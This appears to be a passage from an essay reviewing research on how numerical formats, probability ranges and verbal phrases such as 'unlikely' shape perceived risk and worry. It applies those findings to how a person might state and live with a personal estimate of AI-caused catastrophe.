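|---|---|---|
| "1 in 10" instead of "10%" or "10 in 100" | Higher | Higher |
| "10 in 100" instead of "10%" | No difference | Not measured |
| A grid of 100 figures, 10 of them colored, instead of a number | Lower | Unclear |
| The same grid next to "10 in 100" | No difference | No difference |
| Only the 10 colored figures, instead of a number | Higher | No difference |
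| "10% chance of disease" instead of "90% chance of no disease" | Higher | Unclear |
| The chances of other events alongside the number | No difference | No difference |

The first row describes the 1-in-X effect, which appeared in 16 of the 22 findings on it. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* found that the "1 in x" format raised perceived risk by 30 percentage points compared with a percentage, while "x in 100" raised it by 11. Ancker and colleagues found no difference between percentages and "x in 100", so the 11-point increase may not be reliable. In the COVID-19 experiment, the gap between formats seemed to narrow for the smallest risk, 0.1%.

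The effect can change how people choose with small sums of money. In *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023) gave people £1 and asked them to choose between a certain loss of 5 pence and a lottery with a 5% chance of losing the whole pound. The average loss was the same for both options. Fewer people chose the lottery when the chance of losing was written as "1 in 20" than when it was written as "5 in 100". The difference remained when the certain loss was 6 pence, which made the lottery the better deal, but disappeared at 7 pence, so the format affected choices only when the options were close in value.

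Nobody has settled why the 1-in-X effect happens. In the jellybean experiment, some people chose as if larger numbers meant a larger chance. In the 1-in-X effect, smaller numbers make the chance seem larger, and Pighin and colleagues write that researchers don't yet know when each effect occurs. One suggestion is that a single case is easy to imagine, so a patient who reads that 1 in 20 people have a bad reaction can picture being that person.

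If that is the reason, the effect may not carry over to human extinction, where either everyone dies or no one does. The "1" in a 1 in 10 chance of extinction is one possible future out of ten, which is much harder to picture than one patient out of ten. A grid with ten of its hundred figures colored is a natural way to show a side effect that strikes 10% of patients. In a grid showing extinction risk, each figure would have to stand for a possible future of the whole world, and readers could easily think it meant that 10% of humanity will die.

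The table also suggests that perceived likelihood is easier to change than worry. Showing only the colored figures made a risk look more likely without making people more concerned. In *Too Worried to Judge*, a study of medical scenarios, people found grids easier to understand than written frequencies. But average worry about breast cancer was 5.24 with grids and 5.04 with frequencies, a small difference compared with the variation between people.

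Gain and loss wording follows a similar pattern. Eight findings compared stating the chance of something bad happening with stating the chance of it not happening. Four found that the first wording made the bad outcome seem more likely, and four found no effect. The two findings on feelings showed no difference. The evidence for good outcomes is more consistent. In all eleven findings, stating the chance of success made success seem more likely than stating the chance of failure did. The engineer could therefore try telling herself that there is a 90% chance AI does not cause a catastrophe. This expresses the same credence but might make survival seem a little more likely. It is unclear whether she would worry less.

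Most studies of this kind record people's reactions soon after they first see a number. Someone who has held a p(doom) of 10% for years already knows that it equals 1 in 10 and leaves a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Restating it in either of these forms probably has less effect on her than on a patient who has just learned of a risk.

### Seeing "1 in X" and answering in "1 in X"

Risks look larger when people read them as "1 in X". This seems to conflict with the finding that the public gave far smaller estimates when they answered in that format.

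The first finding helps to explain the second, because a format that makes a given risk seem larger leads survey respondents with no settled view to state a smaller one. A patient who reads a risk starts with a number and forms an impression of its size, but these respondents start with a vague impression and look for a number to match. Suppose a respondent finds "1 in 50" more threatening than "2%", although they are equal. If she wants to express mild concern, 2% may feel about right, but 1 in 50 will feel too strong, so she will choose a smaller risk, such as 1 in 200.

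This can't account for a 600,000-fold difference, because the 1-in-X effect is modest and may shrink as risks get smaller. Most of the drop probably came from the numbers respondents thought of using. Few people write 0.001% without prompting, whereas X can be as large as they like, and the list of examples had just shown them an X of 10 million. The last row of the table fits this account, because mentioning the chances of other events had no effect on people who already had a number in front of them. Such comparisons may matter much more to people who have to come up with a number themselves.

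The two findings also have different consequences for someone who worries. If the engineer rewrites "10%" as "1 in 10", she keeps her belief and may feel slightly worse. If she makes a new estimate by comparing the risk with the odds of being killed by lightning or becoming president, she may end up with a tiny number and feel better, but she will have learned nothing about AI. A number like 1 in 30 million is not her credence unless she really thinks an AI catastrophe is less likely than a particular newborn becoming president.

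### Precision and expertise

The superforecasters' 0.38% is the median answer from a group, on a type of question for which, in Karger's words, "we don't know how to elicit forecasts". A figure that precise suggests that they could tell it apart from 0.39%. The experts' 3% also suggests that people who know the subject have worked it out.

The tournament gives some idea of how far that trust is justified. By the time of the institute's 2025 post, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. Experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters, and both were far more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters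 had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these near-term questions and their estimates of existential risk. A reader therefore can't use a forecaster's job title or good record so far to decide whether to believe 3% or 0.38%. This supports the critics who say that an AI researcher's 10% sounds more authoritative than it is.

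Extra digits might make this worse, but the evidence is thin. Ancker and colleagues found one good study in which more digits made a health risk seem more likely, though the effect did not increase steadily with each digit. That result also concerns how likely the risk seems, not how expert the speaker seems. Someone stating a personal p(doom) can avoid most of the problem by rounding to "about 10%", with little downside, though whether finer numbers make forecasts more accurate is a separate question.

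### Why state a number anyway

Karger replies to the critics that people can't avoid relying on estimates. Anyone who proposes or opposes a law on AI is assuming something about how large the risk is. If they state the number, others can see where they disagree. Words can hide this. For example, Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%.

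Asking for numbers can also show that people disagree about something other than what they seemed to. In a later project the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the world's population, the worried group said 40% and the skeptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous, which would have been hard to notice if they had only called themselves "worried" and "skeptical".

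Karger recommends trying several estimates in any decision that depends on them and seeing whether the decision changes. When the researcher Matt Clancy studied whether the benefits of faster science outweigh its dangers, his results depended heavily on whether he used the experts' forecasts or the superforecasters'. Karger thinks this is a reason to be less confident in the conclusion rather than to trust one group. The engineer can run the same test on her own plans. If she would keep the same job and savings whether the risk was 2% or 10%, she doesn't need to work out which figure is correct before deciding.

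## Ranges and the worry they add or relieve

Someone who can't choose between 2% and 10% could give both as a range, as Hinton does when he puts the risk at 10% to 20%. A range might feel better than a single number because they no longer have to defend an exact figure. It might also feel worse, because its upper end is higher than their best estimate and its width is a reminder of how little anyone knows. The relevant studies mostly concern medical or environmental risks, and in all of them the participants were reacting to someone else's uncertainty.

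### Ellsberg's urns

The classic example of a dislike of uncertain odds is a thought experiment that the economist Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all either red or black. The first holds 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the second. A player chooses an urn, draws a ball and wins $100 if it is red. Many people choose the first urn, and many of them choose it again if black wins instead.

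No credence can justify both choices. A player who cares only about the chance of winning, and who prefers the first urn when red wins, must think that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. But then black has more than a 50% chance in the second, and she should switch urns when black wins. Since she doesn't, she must be avoiding the second urn for a reason other than the probability of losing. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose probability is itself uncertain. As with the bent coin before the first toss, 50% is a sensible credence for the second urn, but many people would rather bet on something else.

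Researchers who study how patients react to risks use "ambiguity aversion" more loosely, applying it when people worry more about a risk of "5% to 13%" than about one of "9%". The patients may dislike not knowing the odds, which would be ambiguity aversion. But they may instead have concluded that their risk is close to 13%, and so be worried about a bigger risk. For the engineer with a 10% p(doom), the first reaction would be unpleasant but would not change her credence. The second would raise her credence even though she had learned nothing about AI.

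### 9%, or 5% to 13%

The physician Paul Han and his colleagues ran the best-known tests. They began with focus groups of 48 American adults, who discussed being told that their risk of colon cancer was 9%, or that it was between 5% and 13%. The range worried most of them more, but it worried some less, and others didn't care either way, according to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on how people react to uncertainty.

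*Communication of uncertainty regarding individualized cancer risk estimates* (Han, Klein and colleagues, 2011) describes two later web experiments. Participants were 40 or older and had to imagine that the estimate was theirs. In the first, 240 people saw either the single number or the range, shown as text or as a bar graph running from 0 to 100%. They then rated how worried they would feel about developing colon cancer, from "not at all" to "extremely", and how high their risk seemed.

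The range raised both worry and perceived risk when presented in text but lowered both when shown in a graph, according to a summary by van der Bles and colleagues. The second experiment, with 135 people, added explanatory text and pictures, and the two formats then had similar effects. The graph's advantage may therefore depend on details of its design.

The experiments don't show why the graph helped. One plausible reason is that 13% is the most alarming part of "5% to 13%" in a sentence, whereas both ends of the range sit near the bottom of a bar that goes up to 100%. That would explain why the range in the graph didn't frighten people, but not why it worried them less than the single number did, because people saw the single number on the same kind of bar. With only about 60 people per version, part of that difference may be chance.

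The range's effect also depended on dispositional optimism, a general expectation that things will turn out well. Very optimistic people worried less after seeing the range than after seeing the single number. Less optimistic people showed more of the aversion that the researchers had expected. Optimists may have focused on the 5% in "5% to 13%" and pessimists on the 13%. If so, the range mostly amplified people's existing outlook.

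The size of these effects is hard to judge because the 2011 paper gave no means or standard deviations for worry. Another group planning a replication had to assume a medium-sized effect. That replication, *Investigating the psychological impact of communicating epistemic uncertainty* (2024), gave 239 Dutch adults the same risk figures, either 9% or 5% to 13%. All of them imagined being a person described in a short scenario. Half entered that person's details into an online risk calculator and received a "personal" risk, while the other half read the same figure as the general risk of colon cancer.

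Overall, the range did not significantly affect worry and accounted for only about 0.3% of the variation in it. But among people who had used the calculator, the range made the risk seem higher, as the researchers had predicted. It also raised their worry slightly, though this result fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who read the general figure, the range had no significant effect on perceived risk or worry.

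It isn't clear that ranges hurt when the risk is one's own. People who used the calculator unexpectedly worried less than people who read the general figure, and they didn't find their estimate significantly more relevant to them. Even with the range, their worry was only low to moderate. The researchers guess that people may have expected a calculator to return one exact answer and found a range unsettling.

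A p(doom) fits neither group well. It describes a risk to everybody, like the general figure, but the worrier reached it by her own reasoning, without a calculator that might have made her expect precision. Someone who states her own range already knew she was unsure before she wrote it down.

### The highest number and the zero

An older test used news stories about environmental risks instead of medical results. In the early 1990s, officials hoped that admitting uncertainty would make the public calmer and more trusting. Johnson and Slovic (1994), in *Explaining Uncertainty in Health Risk Assessment*, pointed out that almost nobody had checked whether it did, so they wrote fake newspaper stories to test the idea. Most of the stories were about "butydin", an invented chemical leaking into drinking water from a waste site. In some stories, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put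 the additional risk of cancer at 1 in 1,000, and in others at 1 in a million.

In the most informative study, 180 people in Eugene, Oregon, each read one story. Some stories gave only a single estimate of the risk, while others added that the true risk could be as low as zero or as high as ten times the estimate. Of the people who read the range, 73% said they were somewhat or very worried and 34% rated the risk as high, compared with 58% and 14% of those who read only the estimate.

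These figures leave out almost half of the participants. Johnson and Slovic counted only the 92 people who correctly reported whether their story gave a risk and whether it was a single number or a range. People who read a single number were much more likely to get this wrong, possibly because every story also mentioned the ordinary lifetime risk of cancer, 1 in 4. So the exclusions removed different kinds of people from the two groups, and the comparison is no longer a properly randomized one. The gap between 73% and 58% is also too small to be significant by itself with so few people. (The significant result in the report presumably comes from the full worry scale.)

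Johnson and Slovic then tried to strengthen the effect. They moved the waste site to Eugene itself, explained why the estimate was uncertain, and told readers that such uncertainty is normal in science. With 217 new participants, the range made the risk seem somewhat higher but had no significant effect on worry. The explanation may have made the range less worrying, or the earlier effect may have been weak. Readers who agreed that good science usually includes a range of uncertainty tended to be less worried, though people who trust scientists may have been calmer anyway.

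The evidence about what readers paid attention to is more consistent. In focus groups, many people who had read "as low as zero, or as high as one in a hundred" focused on the 1 in 100. Johnson and Slovic later gave 280 Eugene residents, mostly students, a questionnaire about a similar range, reported in *Lay views on uncertainty in environmental health risk assessment* (1998). About half agreed that the highest number was the correct one, although the text named a much lower figure as the most likely. When they had to give their own estimate, only 14% put the community's risk at or above the top of the range, according to Johnson and Slovic's 2003 summary, *Public Response to Uncertainty in Environmental Risk Estimates*.

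People found the lower end much less believable, especially when it was zero. One focus-group member ignored the zero because officials "wouldn't have reported it if there was zero risk". Another found it absurd that an agency could say a chemical causes cancer yet be unable to say whether there was any risk. Their reasoning has some basis. Agencies don't usually issue announcements about harmless things, so an announcement is some evidence that the risk isn't zero.

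In two experiments, adding a lower end to a frightening figure didn't calm people much, which is what we would expect if they discount the lower end. In Johnson and Slovic's first study, with 272 people, the ranges extended only downwards from the estimate, in some cases to zero, and had no detectable effect. This is weak evidence, because most readers of the single number also thought they had seen a range. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification* (Wiedemann, Boerner and Freudenstein, 2021) reports a cleaner test with German university students. Some read that power lines might account for 2,400 cases of childhood leukemia worldwide, and others read that the number might be between 100 and 2,400. The researchers expected the lower figure to make the risk seem smaller, but it made no difference to how large the risk seemed or to whether the students thought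 the text would raise fears.

Much of the reaction to butydin was about the EPA. Of the 56 people who read a range and recognized it as one, 66% said that discussing it made the agency seem more honest, but 34% said it made the agency seem less competent. One focus-group member called the EPA "honest imbeciles". Readers also wondered whether the range was a way of avoiding the cost of a clean-up. The engineer has no reason to think that her own lower figure of 5% is public relations or a way to hide a clean-up bill, so she may distrust it less than the lower end of someone else's range, though no one seems to have tested this.

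### What readers put in the middle

A range gives two numbers and leaves the reader to guess how likely the values between them are. *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015) reports three studies of these guesses, which varied widely. Most people thought either that every value in the range was equally likely or that values near the middle were more likely, as in a bell curve, but some thought the values at the two ends were the most likely. More numerate people and people who also saw a best estimate tended to assume a bell curve. A simple graph reduced the disagreement.

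A bell curve is often the right guess for a measurement, but it is wrong for the engineer's range. She estimates the risk at 5% in a scenario she considers 80% likely and at 30% in one she considers 20% likely, so values in the middle of the range match neither estimate. Numerate readers are especially likely to misread her range as a bell curve.

The table shows the probability a reader might take away from her range, and from a much wider one.

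| How the reader fills in the range | "5% to 30%" | "10% to 90%" |
|---|---|---|
| Believes the lower end | 5% | 10% |
| Treats all values as equally likely, or assumes a bell curve | 17.5% | 50% |
| Believes the upper end | 30% | 90% |

None of the three readings of "5% to 30%" gives her actual credence of 10%. She can prevent this by saying "about 10%, though I could see it being 5% or 30%". Neither Han's first experiment nor the Dutch replication tested a range together with a single number, so they can't show whether adding the number makes a range less worrying. The butydin stories gave both, and many readers still focused on the top of the range.

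People also interpret ranges to suit their existing beliefs. Dieckmann, Gregory and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing What You Want to See*, found that readers' worldviews affected which parts of a range they considered likely, including in ranges about global warming. Differences in numeracy and reasoning test scores didn't account for the effect, but the effect was smaller when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear.

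Those readers were interpreting somebody else's range, so they could honestly misunderstand it. The engineer knows what hers means, but she may remember the ends and forget how much weight she gave them. On a bad night she can take the 30% from "5% to 30%" as her own considered view, and on a good day she can take the 5%. Either could feel like a new estimate, although neither is. This is harder to do with a single number, which is an argument for keeping "about 10%" in the sentence.

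### People who prefer the range

Some people find a range reassuring. One of Johnson and Slovic's focus-group members said "I feel more comfortable with something like this" than with a definite figure such as 1 in 1,000, because it was hard to imagine how anyone could work that out. Another had always assumed the uncertainty was vast and was encouraged that the agency admitted it. Both comments would also apply to p(doom). Someone who thinks "10%" is falsely precise may be relieved to stop using it.

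People can prefer an open statement of uncertainty even when it worries them more. In a British experiment, 111 members of the public each watched two videos of a consultation about either headaches or a change in bowel habit. The doctor openly admitted being unsure of the diagnosis in only one video. Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, estimated that 64% of people would prefer the more open doctor. But the open version increased worry by 1.14 points on a 0 to 10 scale. It had no significant effect on trust or on how competent the doctor seemed.

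The doctors expressed their uncertainty in words, so the experiment didn't test numerical ranges. But it suggests that the form people say they prefer may not be the one that worries them least. The engineer could prefer a range because she finds it more truthful and sleep slightly worse because of it, which she might accept.

The best evidence that a range can comfort people comes from a survey of 505 Australians, most of whom had had cancer, reported in *Using scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer* (Kiely et al., 2013). The survey described how a doctor could give a patient either the median survival time alone or a best case, a worst case and a typical case. If the median is 12 months, for example, the doctor might say that the unluckiest tenth of patients live three months or less, about half live between six months and two years, and the luckiest tenth live three years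 or more.

Sixty percent of respondents thought the three scenarios would be reassuring, compared with 40% for the median alone, and 24% thought the scenarios would upset people, compared with 36% for the median. For their own prognosis, 88% wanted all three scenarios and 5% wanted only the median. Because respondents were considering a hypothetical patient, the survey measured what they expected to be comforting, not how worried anyone was after hearing a prognosis.

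### Months of life and percentages of doom

Kiely's scenarios are a range of outcomes that could happen to the patient, such as living for three months or for three years. "5% to 13%" is a range of probabilities. The patient either gets colon cancer or doesn't, and the range describes how well the doctors know the odds.

A single probability already conveys uncertainty about the outcome. If a patient's risk of dying within five years is 30%, about 30 of 100 similar patients will die in that time, and no one can say whether he will be one of them. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* uses this point to argue that doctors should not routinely present the uncertainty around the 30% itself. A patient who is still absorbing the uncertainty about his outcome may gain little from hearing how uncertain the estimate is.

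Dieckmann's readers filled in both kinds of range in much the same way, but the two probably differ in how much comfort they can give. Patients can hear "twelve months" as a date of death, and the scenarios correct this by showing that half of patients live longer, some of them much longer. But a p(doom) of 10% already implies a 90% chance that the catastrophe never happens, so widening it to "5% to 30%" adds no new way for things to go well.

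A worried person could instead ask for a range of outcomes about AI, such as a best, typical and worst case for the world in 2050. For the engineer, the typical case would not be a catastrophe, because she thinks the chance of one is only 10%. That might be more comforting than any range of percentages. But the worst case would have to include everyone's death, and anyone describing it would have to picture it. Kiely's respondents were also dealing with an illness that doctors have seen in many thousands of people, so doctors know what the luckiest tenth can expect.

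The lack of a track record may also affect how readers respond to a range. Wiedemann and colleagues describe a study in which people accepted a message about rising sea levels more readily when it gave the best and worst cases. This benefit disappeared when the message added that scientists couldn't fully quantify the uncertainty, a caveat that an honest p(doom) range would nearly always need.

### "10% to 90%"

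Lists of p(doom) estimates, including Wikipedia's, have credited Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic in 2024, with the widest well-known range, "10% to 90%". These lists don't usually give the event, the deadline or the conversation that the figure came from, so a reader can't tell what the two ends of the range stand for. It is safer to treat the range as a figure attributed to him than as a forecast in his own words.

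Read literally, the range rules out only the most confident optimists and the most confident pessimists. That is still a definite position, and one that many people would dispute: the danger is too great to ignore, and catastrophe is not a foregone conclusion. As a guide to action it is much less definite. Suppose three people each think that the risk is 10% if some theory of AI is right and 90% if it is wrong. The first gives the theory an 80% chance, the second 50% and the third 20%. Their overall credences are 26%, 50% and 74%, and all three could truthfully say "10% to 90%". (How anyone could later grade such a range for accuracy is a separate problem.)

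The studies of butydin and colon cancer used far narrower ranges than Leike's, which spans eighty percentage points. Even 5% to 13% spans only eight, and the outcome is unlikely at any point within it. Readers of Leike's range will think that AI probably won't cause a catastrophe if they take the lower end, and that it almost certainly will if they take the upper end. If optimists and pessimists do favor different ends, they could form opposite expectations from the same range about whether they will live to old age.

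If the engineer fixed on the upper end of the range, 30% instead of 10%, she might not feel much more worried. Johnson and Slovic's readers rated their worry at 3.09 out of 4 when the stated risk was 1 in 1,000 and at 2.70 when it was 1 in a million, so a thousandfold increase in risk raised worry by 0.39 points. If worry rose by the same amount each time the risk was multiplied by a given factor, tripling the risk would add about 0.06 points. This is a crude extrapolation from very small risks, but it fits the other evidence that fear responds only weakly to probability. Fixing on the upper end would mainly harm her judgment, because she would make decisions about her job and savings as though the risk were three times what she believes it is.

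Fixing on 90% is likely to be worse. Although 90% is less than double the 50% that a neutral reader would take from the same range, it means the future is almost certainly lost, when at 50% it could go either way. A reader who could still plan for retirement at 50%, if uneasily, may see no point at 90%. She would also have reached 90% without any argument for it, from a range whose author was saying, if anything, that he didn't know.

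## Words such as "unlikely" and "possible"

Someone who dislikes both single numbers and ranges can use words instead. The engineer could say "unlikely", "a small chance" or "a real possibility". Her choice will affect how listeners understand the risk, and the phrase she repeats to herself may affect her too.

### Which number a word stands for

When researchers ask people to translate the same phrase into a percentage, the answers differ more than most people realize, as Teigen explains in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (2022). In one study, translations of "not certain" ranged from 5% to 70%. In medicine, even the average translations vary. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 33 studies, found that the averages ranged from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common".

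How people interpret "unlikely" depends on how they are asked. When asked for a number, people in one British and Irish sample put "rather unlikely" at 27% on average. But when asked which outcomes are "unlikely", people most often pick ones that never happen, such as an exam grade that no student got, according to *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*. So one listener could take "an AI catastrophe is unlikely" to mean a risk of about one in four, while another could take it to mean that there won't be one.

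Adding a number helps, but the order matters. The same guidance describes an experiment with a 20% chance. People who read "unlikely" or "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to apply it to outcomes at the far end of what was possible, or beyond it. People who read "20% chance (unlikely)" did not. The engineer would therefore do better to say "about 10%, so unlikely" than "unlikely, about 10%". (Some organizations publish scales that define each word numerically, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of displaying the definitions, but few people consult a scale when talking about the end of the world.)

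### When the outcome is terrible

The meaning of a word also depends on what it describes. In 1990 the psychologists Elke Weber and Denis Hilton asked people to put numbers on probability words in medical scenarios. More serious outcomes tended to get higher numbers, once the researchers allowed for how common each outcome seemed. They needed to allow for this because people know that serious illnesses are usually rarer than mild ones, and so may read "a chance of a brain tumor" as a lower number than "a chance of a cold". In 2011 Adam Harris and Adam Corner used environmental scenarios designed to avoid this problem, and people again read the words as higher probabilities when the outcome was worse.

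One explanation is politeness. Doctors sometimes soften bad news by saying a tumor is "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Teigen notes that patients often recognize this, and a patient who does should revise the risk upward. Readers could treat a cautious statement from an AI company the same way. Another explanation is that underestimating a terrible risk usually does more harm than overestimating it, so people guess high.

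The first explanation doesn't apply to someone describing her own belief, since she has no reason to be tactful with herself. The second might apply. If "a real possibility" sounds like more than 10% when it refers to everyone's death, using the phrase could push the engineer's own estimate upward. But people attach lower numbers to a word when the event is rare, and human extinction has never happened. It isn't clear which effect would be stronger, and the scenarios in these experiments were far less severe than extinction.

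### Toward the event or away from it

In 1999 Teigen and Wibecke Brun told people about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Some read that there was "some possibility" it would help her, and nearly all of them said she should try it. Others read that it was "quite uncertain" that it would help, and only a third recommended it. Both phrases correspond to a probability of about 30% to 35%. Of the people who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

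Probability words differ in what Teigen calls directionality. "Possible", "likely" and "a chance" direct attention to the event happening, while "unlikely", "doubtful" and "not certain" direct it to the event not happening. One test is to have people complete a sentence that gives a reason. They mention a tennis player's strengths to explain why it is possible that she will win, and her opponent's strengths to explain why it is uncertain.

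This is perhaps the most plausible way for words to affect rumination. The thought "there is a real possibility of catastrophe" naturally leads the engineer to reasons for expecting one, while "a catastrophe is unlikely" leads her to reasons why it may not happen. She already believes all of these reasons and has taken them into account in her 10%, so the phrase only affects which ones she goes over at night. The experiments tested advice and sentence completion, though, not whether anybody felt better.

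"A small chance" is one of the few phrases that can lead people to think either about an event happening or about it not happening. The word "chance" draws attention to the first possibility and "small" to the second. Teigen suggests, from informal observation, that "the chance is small" emphasizes the smallness more than "there is a small chance" does.

Like words, numbers can draw attention to an outcome happening or to it not happening. In the British and Irish sample, most people thought that a speaker who called a rise in share prices "30–40% likely" was drawing attention to the possibility that prices would go up. According to Teigen, when an outcome is undesirable, people mostly give reasons for expecting it even at lower probabilities. So "10%" is probably not a neutral way to state the risk of doom, because it describes the chance of doom happening and the listener has to work out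 the 90% chance that it won't.

Some phrases that point away from an event don't suit bad events. Teigen's example is "It is quite doubtful that you will miss the train", which sounds as if you were trying to miss it. Similarly, "it isn't certain that AI will kill everyone" suggests that someone assumed it would. A worried person who consoles herself with this sentence has made the catastrophe the default. "Unlikely" doesn't have this problem and works equally well for good and bad events.

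The choice of phrase also depends on the previous estimate. People describe a 30% chance of rain as "unlikely" when the forecast has fallen from 50%, but as "a small chance" when it has risen from 10%. Two people with a p(doom) of 10% could therefore prefer opposite phrases because one was previously at 30% and the other at 2%. They would then be expressing relief or alarm about the change, and may still do so long afterward.

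### "Unlikely" in a financial forecast

The direction of a phrase can affect decisions as well as advice. In four experiments, with 201, 439, 435 and 696 participants, people read an imaginary financial expert's forecast in either words or numbers. When the probability was low, they interpreted the words more pessimistically than the equivalent numbers. This difference did not appear when the probability was high, where the words and numbers both pointed toward the event. People inferred the expert's recommendation from the phrase's direction, and these inferences accounted for the effect on their decisions.

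The result suggests that "unlikely" is a less gloomy way to state a p(doom) than "10%". In a financial forecast, "pessimistic" means expecting less of something good. If "unlikely" makes a profit seem less likely than "25%" does, it should make a catastrophe seem less likely too. The engineer might then find "unlikely" more reassuring than her number, though possibly only because it makes the risk seem lower to her. But the four experiments measured inferences and decisions, not worry, and the participants were judging someone else's forecast about money.

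### Words that made side effects seem more likely

In medical trials, words seem to make a risk look bigger than numbers do. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) combined ten trials in which people read a short leaflet about a drug. Some leaflets gave the frequency of a side effect as a number, and others used a word from a scale the European Commission had recommended for drug labels. People who read the words gave much higher estimates of how likely the side effect was.

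| Word in the leaflet | Official meaning | Average estimate, compared with people who saw a number |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 32 percentage points higher |
| Common | 1% to just under 10% | 35 points higher |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to just under 1% | 11 points higher |
| Rare | 0.01% to just under 0.1% | 10 points higher |

The people who saw words were also less satisfied with the leaflet and less willing to take the drug. Even among the people who had just read the correct figure, at most half repeated it when asked for the probability, and those who got it wrong often guessed too high.

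Much of the gap comes from the European Commission's choice of words. Few people would call something that happens to 5% of people "common", so a reader who trusts the leaflet will assume a higher figure. The trials show that these words are bad labels for these frequencies, but they don't show that words in general exaggerate. Büchter and colleagues reply that other words may be no better. In one study, patients in general practice took "almost never" to mean about 10% and "rarely" to mean 7.5%. English may lack ordinary words for very small risks.

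This matters more when a p(doom) is very low. A superforecaster who puts the risk of AI-caused extinction at 0.38% will struggle to find a phrase that people don't read as several percent. Ordinary words can express the engineer's 10%, and because she picks the phrase herself, she can avoid the regulators' mistake.

Later work points in the same direction. Vromans, Pauws and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, had 141 Dutch cancer patients and survivors imagine that they were considering chemotherapy for colon cancer, a disease none of them had had. They estimated their own chance of each side effect:

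| Frequency of the side effect | Average estimate after reading the word alone | Average estimate after reading the word and the number |
|---|---|---|
| "Common" (10 out of 100) | 67.5% | 33.6% |
| "Very common" (40 out of 100) | 74.9% | 53.7% |

Reading "10 out of 100" lowered people's estimates a great deal, but they still put their own risk at more than three times that figure. They weren't necessarily wrong. About half of them had been through chemotherapy, and many had experienced the side effects, so they may have had reason to think themselves more vulnerable than average.

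Some of the descriptions referred to people in general, and others to "men like you" or "women like you" of the participant's age. When the description used only a word, the personal version raised the average estimate for a "common" side effect from 65% to 70%. When it also gave a number, the personal version made no significant difference. A person's own situation may have more effect on how they interpret a vague word when no number is given. But the patients were still interpreting a risk that someone else had given them.

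The evidence is less uniform across a wider set of studies. In *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions*, Smith, Webster and Rubin (2020) found eight studies that compared words with numbers. Words raised people's expectations of side effects in five of them, while the other three had mixed results or found no effect. Büchter and colleagues had already included some of these trials, so the two reviews are not independent.

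These findings are not evidence about worry. Büchter and colleagues would have included results on anxiety, but their ten trials reported none. The trials measured how likely people thought a side effect was, how satisfied they were and what they intended to do, all within minutes of reading the leaflet. Vromans and colleagues also asked how relevant and how uncertain the information seemed, and Smith and colleagues reviewed expectations. Because fear responds only weakly to probability, a word could raise a person's estimate by 35 points while adding very little to their distress.

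A study that Teigen describes comes a little closer to measuring feelings. People read that a medical procedure caused complications in 2 out of 1,000 patients. They rated the complications as more unpleasant when the text called this same number a "high risk" than when it called it a "low risk". If this carries over to AI, keeping "10%" but no longer adding "which is terrifyingly high" could change how bad a catastrophe seems. But people can rate a complication as unpleasant without worrying about it.

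### When several experts use the same word

People who follow the debate about AI usually hear more than one warning that catastrophe is "possible". For example, they might hear it from two researchers and then from a politician who has been talking to both.

In 2021 the psychologists Robert Mislavsky and Celia Gaertig studied how people combine two matching forecasts. When two advisers both put the chance of a share price rising at 60% to 69%, most people concluded the same. But when both advisers called a rise "rather likely", many people concluded that it was "quite likely" or even "very likely". Two forecasts of "rather unlikely" led people to conclude that it was "quite unlikely".

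Mislavsky and Gaertig thought this happened because "rather likely" is a high probability and "rather unlikely" a low one. Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, in *Combining verbal forecasts*, suspected it was instead because of directionality, which is whether a phrase points toward the event or away from it. To separate the two explanations, they added "a chance", which points toward the event although people put it at 42%, and "not completely certain", which points away from it although people put it at 52%. Their 597 participants rated how likely a share price was to rise, from 1 to 10, after one analyst's forecast and again after a second analyst gave the same forecast.

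| What both analysts said | Average change after the second forecast |
|---|---|
| "30–40% likely" | +0.55 |
| "60–70% likely" | +0.50 |
| "A chance" | +0.86 |
| "Rather likely" | +1.01 |
| "Rather unlikely" | −0.66 |
| "Not completely certain" | −0.52 |

The effect of repetition depended on whether a phrase pointed toward or away from the event, rather than on the probability it suggested. Hearing "a chance" twice made the rise seem more likely, although the phrase suggests less than 50%, and hearing "not completely certain" twice made it seem less likely. Repeating a number also made the rise seem more likely, which Mislavsky and Gaertig hadn't found, but the effect was smaller than for phrases that point toward the event.

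People who were asked twice may have changed their estimates partly because they felt they were supposed to. Another experiment avoided this by giving some people a single forecast and others a pair. Estimates averaged 50% when people heard either "a chance" or "rather likely", but 54% when they heard both, one from each analyst. For "rather unlikely" and "not quite certain", the average was 40% separately and 33% together. These effects were smaller but in the same direction. People also thought that analysts using such pairs of phrases broadly agreed, whereas analysts who said "30–40%" and "60–70%" seemed to disagree. Experts who all call AI catastrophe "a serious possibility" may therefore seem to agree more than they do.

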